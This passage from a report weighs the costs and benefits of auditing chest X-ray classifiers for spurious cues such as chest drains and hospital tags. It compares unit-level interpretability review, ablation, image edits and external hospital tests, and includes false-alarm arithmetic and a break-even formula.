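| Tests | $9,600 | $960 | $4,800 |
| Total | $22,028 | $7,963 | $13,523 |

Ablation has no line of its own because it costs almost nothing. Ablating a unit in the last layer only requires subtracting its weight times its recorded activation from the log-odds. Ablating units in earlier layers requires new forward passes, but ablating 1,000 such units on 400 X-rays would take only 11 minutes and cost less than $0.40.

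The language model's shortlist costs more to check than the list of influential units because it is longer. The extra expense may be worthwhile, since influential units often respond to real signs of disease, while the shortlist includes units whose pictures look wrong, some of which the influence ranking would leave out.

The share of units that the reader flags has the largest effect on the cost of the full review, because each flagged unit means more work for the radiologist and the engineer. Halving that share would save $6,800, compared with $4,800 for halving the time per test, $1,000 for halving the reading time and $14 for halving the price of computing. The full review would cost about $12,500 if the reader flagged 3 per cent of the units and about $27,500 at 14 per cent. In a review of only the 100 most influential units, the set-up matters most, since it makes up 80 per cent of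 the total cost.

Repairing the model costs extra. The Goodfire researchers used 600 labelled X-rays, balanced by diagnosis and by drain, to find the drain's direction. Labelling that many would cost $2,400 if a radiologist spent one minute on each, and 20 hours of an engineer's time would cost another $2,400. Retraining only the last layer needs very little computing. The repaired model may still not be usable. In Goodfire's experiment, repairs based on the labelled direction closed most of the gap to training on balanced data, but even balanced training gave only 56 per cent accuracy in the worst group.

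Physicians can also compare altered images instead of examining units, as two dermatologists did in the audit of five skin classifiers by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. Two specialists who each compared 2,000 pairs of images, at one minute per pair and $240 an hour, would cost $16,000 in total. That is more than the reader and the radiologist cost in the full review, but comparing images can reveal cues that no single unit represents.

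### False alarms and missed cues

Most of the units that even a fairly careful reader flags will be false alarms, because sound units are so common. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 units respond mainly to a spurious cue, and the reader is wrong 13 per cent of the time, as the crowd workers were. The reader would flag 17 of the 20 but also 127 of the 980 sound units, so nearly nine in ten flagged units would be false alarms.

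A second reader who looks only at the flagged units, as in the survey by Neuhaus and colleagues, would add about $290 to the cost. If the two readers' errors were independent, this would save about $4,500 of the radiologist's time but lose two more of the spurious units, leaving 15 spurious and 17 sound units flagged. In practice, both readers may make the same mistake, such as taking a drain for the edge of a rib, so the real benefit would be smaller.

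The tests can raise false alarms too. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless cue, an auditor who tests 20 harmless cues has a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one. Repeating every positive test on new X-rays lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. Each repeat costs $480, probably far less than the cost of delaying a sound model for several weeks.

Missed cues are harder to notice. Li and colleagues tested their agent on ten extra models, each with two planted cues. It found both cues in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. The researchers think it tended to stop once it had found one. An auditor who stops after finding the round tag could miss the scanner's grain in the same way.

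An audit is worth its cost, on average, if

p · d · H > C + (1 − p) · a · D

where p is the chance that the model has a harmful fault of this kind, d is the chance that the audit finds it, and H is the cost of the harm this would prevent. C is the price of the audit, a is the chance that it condemns a sound model, and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose H is $1 million, D is $100,000 and a is 5 per cent. If the full review costs $22,000 and finds 60 per cent of such faults, it is worth doing when p is above 4.5 per cent. If the review of the 100 most influential units costs $8,000 and finds 30 per cent, it breaks even at 4.3 per cent. At slightly higher values of p, the full review becomes the better choice. When p is 20 per cent, its average net benefit is $94,000, against $48,000 for the smaller review.

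The least certain of these numbers is d, because neither the reader studies nor the trials with planted cues tested a complete audit. The value of an audit also depends on how people treat a clean result. If p starts at 20 per cent, a clean full review lowers it to 9.5 per cent, but a clean review of the 100 most influential units lowers it only to 15.6 per cent. A hospital that skipped its own tests because of the smaller review could end up worse off than with no audit.

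### Comparing an external test

An external test at one new hospital might cost about $15,200. This assumes that an engineer spends 60 hours getting permission, collecting the images and running the model ($7,200), and that two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays at a minute per X-ray ($8,000). If 200 of the X-rays show pneumonia, an AUC near 0.85 would have a margin of error of about ±0.035.

The price depends heavily on how common the disease is. At a clinic where 1 per cent of X-rays show pneumonia, the radiologists would have to label about 20,000 to find 200 cases, which would cost $160,000. Existing radiology reports could help pick out likely cases, but labels taken from reports can be wrong, as they probably were in part of Zech and colleagues' data.

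For a hospital choosing one product, a test on its own X-rays is usually the better use of money. The test measures how well the product works on that hospital's patients, can catch failures whatever their cause, and does not require access to the model's weights.

A developer selling to 20 hospitals, however, would pay $304,000 to test at all of them, while a full review costs $22,000 once. The review cannot replace every local test, but the developer can use it to decide where to test first. For example, if the network responds to round outlines, the developer should start with hospitals that use tags of other shapes.

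An audit is also better value when the cue accompanies the disease everywhere, as chest drains do with pneumothorax, because more external tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If someone already suspects drains, a much cheaper option is to pay a radiologist about $800 to mark which of 200 pneumothorax patients have one. The developer could then score the model separately on patients with and without drains.

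Image edits are the cheapest way to check any cue that someone can already name. Testing ten familiar ones, such as tags, borders and printed text, would cost $4,800, plus $1,600 to confirm the diagnoses on the test X-rays. A developer with $25,000 could buy either these edits and one external test or a full review of the units. The edits and external test are the better first purchase because they cover the known cues and give some protection against unknown ones. If the model then does badly at the new hospital and none of the ten cues explains it, the developer has a good reason to pay for the full review.
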